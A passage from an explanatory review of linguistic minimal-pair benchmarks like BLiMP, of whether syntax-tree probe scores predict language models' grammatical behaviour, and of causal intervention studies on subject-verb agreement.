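OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine sets in the benchmark and above 95% on seven, but some of the sets still allow a word-position rule. In both "The boy said the girl likes herself" and "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", matching the pronoun to the nearest noun gives the right answer. GPT-2's low score in the last row may also reflect a surface cue. "Wanna" is rare in written text, and the researchers suggest that the model relied on which question words and verbs usually appear together.

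They used both native speakers and language models to find unnatural sentences, and using models this way can make a benchmark easier. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that the pairs language models reject as faulty tend to be ones that other language models get wrong, even when people accept them. The models also missed most of the pairs that people rejected. The study tested ten open models of up to 9 billion parameters, so the effect on a score like GPT-5.4's is unknown.

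Prompted scores need similar care. In *Explain-then-Process* (2025), GPT-4o scored 95.2% on a selection of BLiMP sets when the prompt explained the grammar and asked for step-by-step reasoning. This tests whether a model can apply a rule given in the prompt, which is different from preferring the grammatical sentence without that help.

### Choosing a source of sentences

*TatBLiMP* (2026), a benchmark for the Tatar language, describes the choice as a trade-off between scale, coverage and quality. Human checks help with quality but don't remove surface cues, and they can make labels look more certain than they are. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) points out that individual raters' judgments matched BLiMP's labels only 88.6% of the time, less often than the majority verdicts did.

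| Source | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Natural and varied wording | Subjects are often first or next to the verb, and attractors are rare |
| Edited real sentences | One small difference between the sentences in a pair | Noun positions stay as they were, and the edit can add a cue |
| Templates | Attractors, distance and the frequency of rare structures | Sentences share a pattern, and their meanings can be odd |
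| Examples by linguists | Plausible meanings and a wide range of structures | There are few sentences, and some pairs differ in more than grammar |

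## Do probing scores predict how a model handles grammar?

Scores from dependency-tree probes predict very little about how well a model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The most direct evidence is Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of test across 32 models. Other researchers have changed the vectors inside a model and measured how its predictions changed, which is better evidence about what the model uses.

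### Three tree probes on 32 models

The 32 models had between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one predict the next word, as GPT-2 and Llama do, and seven use the context on both sides of a word, as BERT does. The other four are versions of Google's T5, which has separate parts for processing input and generating output.

Agarwal and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on newspaper sentences with automatically produced trees:

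- The structural probe of Hewitt and Manning turns vectors into distances between words.
- The orthogonal structural probe does the same, but it can only rotate the vectors and then stretch or shrink each dimension.
- The head-word probe picks the word that each word depends on, so its links have a direction.

To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's context-free vector. They then ran the probes on the grammatical sentence of every BLiMP pair and calculated the share of correct links. This gave each model a tree score *x* for each probe, which they compared with its BLiMP accuracy *y* by fitting a line:

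y = β₀ + β₁x + ε

Here β₁ is the change in accuracy associated with a one-unit increase in tree score, and ε is the variation in accuracy that the line doesn't explain. If tree scores measured grammatical ability, β₁ should be clearly positive.

β₁ could also be positive because some models have more informative vectors in general, which would help on both tests. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe on word meaning. For pairs of words with the same part of speech, the probe predicted the distance between their GloVe vectors, which are fixed word vectors based on which words occur together.

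The table gives the adjusted R², roughly the share of the differences between models that the line explains. It includes a correction for chance, so it can fall below zero. Asterisks mark significant results.

| Probe | All of BLiMP | Subject-verb agreement | Agreement of "himself" and similar words | Irregular forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.268* | −0.029 |
| Orthogonal | 0.035 | 0.014 | 0.364* | −0.016 |
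| Head-word | −0.033 | 0.041 | 0.005 | −0.026 |
| Control (word meaning) | 0.032 | 0.151 | 0.005 | 0.299* |

None of the tree probes significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP, and the control probe did about as well as the structural probe. The table shows the control probe's results at the layers where the structural probe worked best. At the head-word probe's best layers, the control probe did significantly predict overall accuracy (adjusted R² 0.117), but the slope was tiny. For subject-verb agreement, which depends on finding the right noun, all three tree probes had slightly negative slopes that were not significant.

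### The exception

Agarwal and colleagues tested three tree probes on 13 areas of grammar. Only two of the 39 results were significant, both for pairs like "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". They suspect these two results are due to chance, and point out that the control probe, which is unrelated to trees, predicted accuracy on irregular forms about equally well.

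The control result shows that a correlation of this size can appear without syntax, but it does not show that the exception is spurious. The control probe did not predict agreement of words like "himself", and the structural probe's result stayed significant when the regression included both probes (p = 0.040). But the two significant results are not independent evidence, because structural and orthogonal scores were strongly correlated across models.

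Yang and colleagues' function-word experiments give another reason to doubt a syntactic explanation. They suggested that a content word usually determines the answer in these pairs, so better syntax trees should make little difference.

### Single links and single sentences

A score for the whole tree may not show whether the probe found the link that matters, so Agarwal and colleagues checked that link separately in four difficult BLiMP sets. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", that link is between "prints" and "aggravate".

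On three of the four sets, the probe and the model disagreed on roughly 40% to 60% of the pairs in most models. Either the probe found the link and the model preferred the wrong sentence, or the reverse. Two unrelated tests could easily produce such figures. If the probe is right in a share *a* of cases and the model in a share *b*, unrelated results disagree in

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

of cases. This is 50% when both shares are 0.5, but only 18% when both are 0.9. Less disagreement on an easier set would therefore not show that the probe and the model were connected. Agarwal and colleagues did find less disagreement on easier sets, as this formula would lead us to expect.

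They also compared each model's tree scores for the pairs it got right with its scores for the pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 BLiMP sets had at least five models with significantly better scores for the pairs they got right.

### Explanations other than shortcuts

Shortcuts could explain the missing correlation. A probe that found most links by picking nearby words would get similar scores from models with good and poor grammar. But the experiment did not test this, and other explanations are possible.

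One possible explanation is that 32 models are too few to detect a relationship. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 four times out of five would take about 85 independent models, and these 32 are not all independent because many are different sizes of the same model.

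The models may also be too similar to each other. Agarwal and colleagues note that BLiMP accuracy varied so little between models that the head-word probe had little to predict.

Noise in either test would also weaken the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

For example, a true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.3 if both tests had a reliability of 0.6. However, neither test seems to be mostly noise. Structural and head-word scores were moderately correlated across models. In their review, Graichen and colleagues found that models that do well in one area of BLiMP tend to do well in others, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. That figure comes from different models, but it suggests that BLiMP accuracy is consistent enough for a good measure of grammatical ability to predict it.

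Pooling different types of model could also hide a correlation within each type or create one that neither type has by itself. After accounting for the amount of training data, Graichen and colleagues estimated that models that predict the next word score about nine points lower on BLiMP than models that read in both directions. The latter also give a tree probe information about later words.

### Probes for grammaticality itself

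Two studies from 2026 trained probes to detect whether a whole sentence is grammatical, which is closer to what BLiMP tests. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged them by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few words. They trained a linear probe on the vector of the last token to tell the originals from the damaged versions.

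The six models tested came from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 9 billion parameters. On BLiMP and two other English collections, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did. The probe did worse than the probabilities when both sentences were grammatical but only one was plausible, so it was not just measuring how likely a sentence was.

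The probe's scores correlated only weakly with sentence probabilities on BLiMP (0.23 to 0.31). Wang and colleagues conclude that the models represent grammaticality separately from probability, at least to some extent. But the correlation could be weak even if the models use this information to predict words, because probability also depends on what a sentence is about, which varies much more across the whole collection than within a minimal pair. The probe may also have learned to detect unusual neighbouring words, such as "What his" in one of the damaged sentences, and short word sequences are enough to solve many BLiMP pairs.

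Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. It averages the vectors of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical ones, then takes the difference:

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

Once the vectors are centred, the probe labels a sentence grammatical if θ · *h* is above zero. Li and Kim fitted it to linguists' examples and tested it on BLiMP, so it couldn't learn the BLiMP templates. They counted a set as a success if the probe did significantly better than one with shuffled labels and the gap was at least five points. The probe succeeded on 13% of the sets for the smallest model and 94% for the largest.

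They then used either the probe or the model's probabilities to choose between the sentences in each pair. The probe scored from 13.4 points lower to 6.9 points higher than the probabilities, and it generally did better in larger models. The probe did better on some sets in nearly every model, while the probabilities did better on others. Li and Kim therefore recommend using both measures.

BLiMP accuracy also tends to rise with model size, so this kind of probe might predict behaviour across a wide range of models, though size could be improving both scores independently. Li and Kim have not established a causal link between their grammaticality direction and a model's syntactic representations.

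### Changing a vector instead of reading it

A probe only reads a vector, whereas an intervention changes something inside the model and measures the effect on its predictions. The experiments that erased number from BERT's vectors and those that hid *que* from a French model were interventions.

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a particular part of a system. Here the parts were neurons, the individual entries in a layer's vectors. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

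1. Give the model "The chef" and divide the probability of "chop" by that of "chops". Suppose the ratio is 0.1, so the model prefers the correct form.
2. Change the subject to "The chefs" and calculate the same ratio. If it is now 10, the total effect of changing the subject is 10/0.1 − 1 = 99.
3. Go back to "The chef", but set one neuron to the value it had for "The chefs". If the ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the indirect effect through that neuron is 0.15/0.1 − 1 = 0.5.

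They repeated this for all the neurons, using 300 prompts for each sentence structure, and compared the most influential 5% in each layer. In GPT-2, the result depended on whether anything stood between subject and verb. In "The athlete confuses", the effects kept growing towards the last layers. With an adverb in between, as in "The kids gently admire", they peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero.

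Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as two agreement mechanisms, one for adjacent words and one for separated words. They found a similar split in Transformer-XL, a model built for long texts. XLNet showed one pattern for all structures, possibly because it trains on many different word orders. But the evidence that XLNet has a single mechanism is mixed. If it did, the same neurons should matter in every structure, but the overlap between structures was smaller than in the other models.

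The two patterns may reflect a difference in how the subject's number reaches the verb, rather than two rules for choosing the subject. GPT-2 predicts the verb from the vector of the word before it. In "The athlete confuses", that word is the subject, so its number is already available there. In "The kids gently admire", attention has to carry the number across "gently". In either case, sentences with adjacent subjects and verbs cannot test how the model handles separated ones.

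The same experiments show that a probe's failure doesn't imply a model's failure. In Diego-Simón and colleagues' tests, tree probes were much less likely to link a subject and verb when adverbs stood between them. In GPT-2, adverbs instead strengthened the preference for the correct verb form, measured as the total effect. Finlayson and colleagues suspect this is because adverbs signal an upcoming verb. The two studies used different models, but GPT-2 had no general difficulty with distance between subject and verb. Its preference weakened when the intervening words included another noun, as in "The mother behind the cars approves".

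### Interventions on newer models

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) studied agreement in six models, from GPT-2 to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Schiffman looked for directions along which the models' vectors varied a lot and that strongly affected the choice between singular verbs ("is", "was") and plural ones ("are", "were").

In each model, removing just one direction made agreement worse, and flipping it reversed the number of the verb, even in freely generated text. This is compatible with the two patterns in GPT-2, because number information could reach the same final direction by different routes. Neither this result nor the experiments that erased number from BERT's vectors show how the models choose the noun that the verb agrees with.

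In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on all 67 BLiMP sets. For each set, they used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units (vector entries) whose values differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set these units to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points when they zeroed randomly chosen units.

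The effect ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B to 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B. A unit can therefore distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences without being necessary for the model's choice. Some sets yielded much the same units in both halves of the data, but removing those units did no more damage than in other sets. However, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement shared more units with one another (15% to 23%) than with other areas of grammar (6% to 8%), which suggests that the models process them partly in the same way.

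### What the field has tested

Graichen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between probing results and behaviour in their review. They combined more than 1,500 accuracy scores from behavioural tests in 113 languages and adjusted for the type of model and the resources available for each language. Accuracy was 11 to 12 points above average for agreement and for word classes and other properties of single words, but about nine points below average for argument structure and negation. Probing studies reported success at similar rates in all areas.

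Graichen and colleagues take this as further evidence that successful probing does not reliably show how good a model's syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them. The comparison is rough because they recorded only whether each probing study reported success, and journals and conferences tend to favour positive results. One study, MultiBLiMP, also supplied 77% of the agreement scores.

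Some of the mismatch between probing and behavioural results may come from the test sentences rather than the method. Most probing studies use natural text, where surface cues usually agree with the grammar, while behavioural studies more often use controlled sentences.

The reviewed studies also cover a limited range of models and languages. Of these studies, 59% tested only models that process text in both directions, 28% tested only models that predict the next word, and 13% tested both. English appeared in 91% of the articles. Probing studies on BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov's critique of the method.

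Graichen and colleagues recommend combining observational tests with interventions and reporting complete results. Of the 25 reviewed papers that report BLiMP scores, only 11 give separate results for each area of grammar, so the published averages are of little use for checking whether a probe predicts performance in a particular area.
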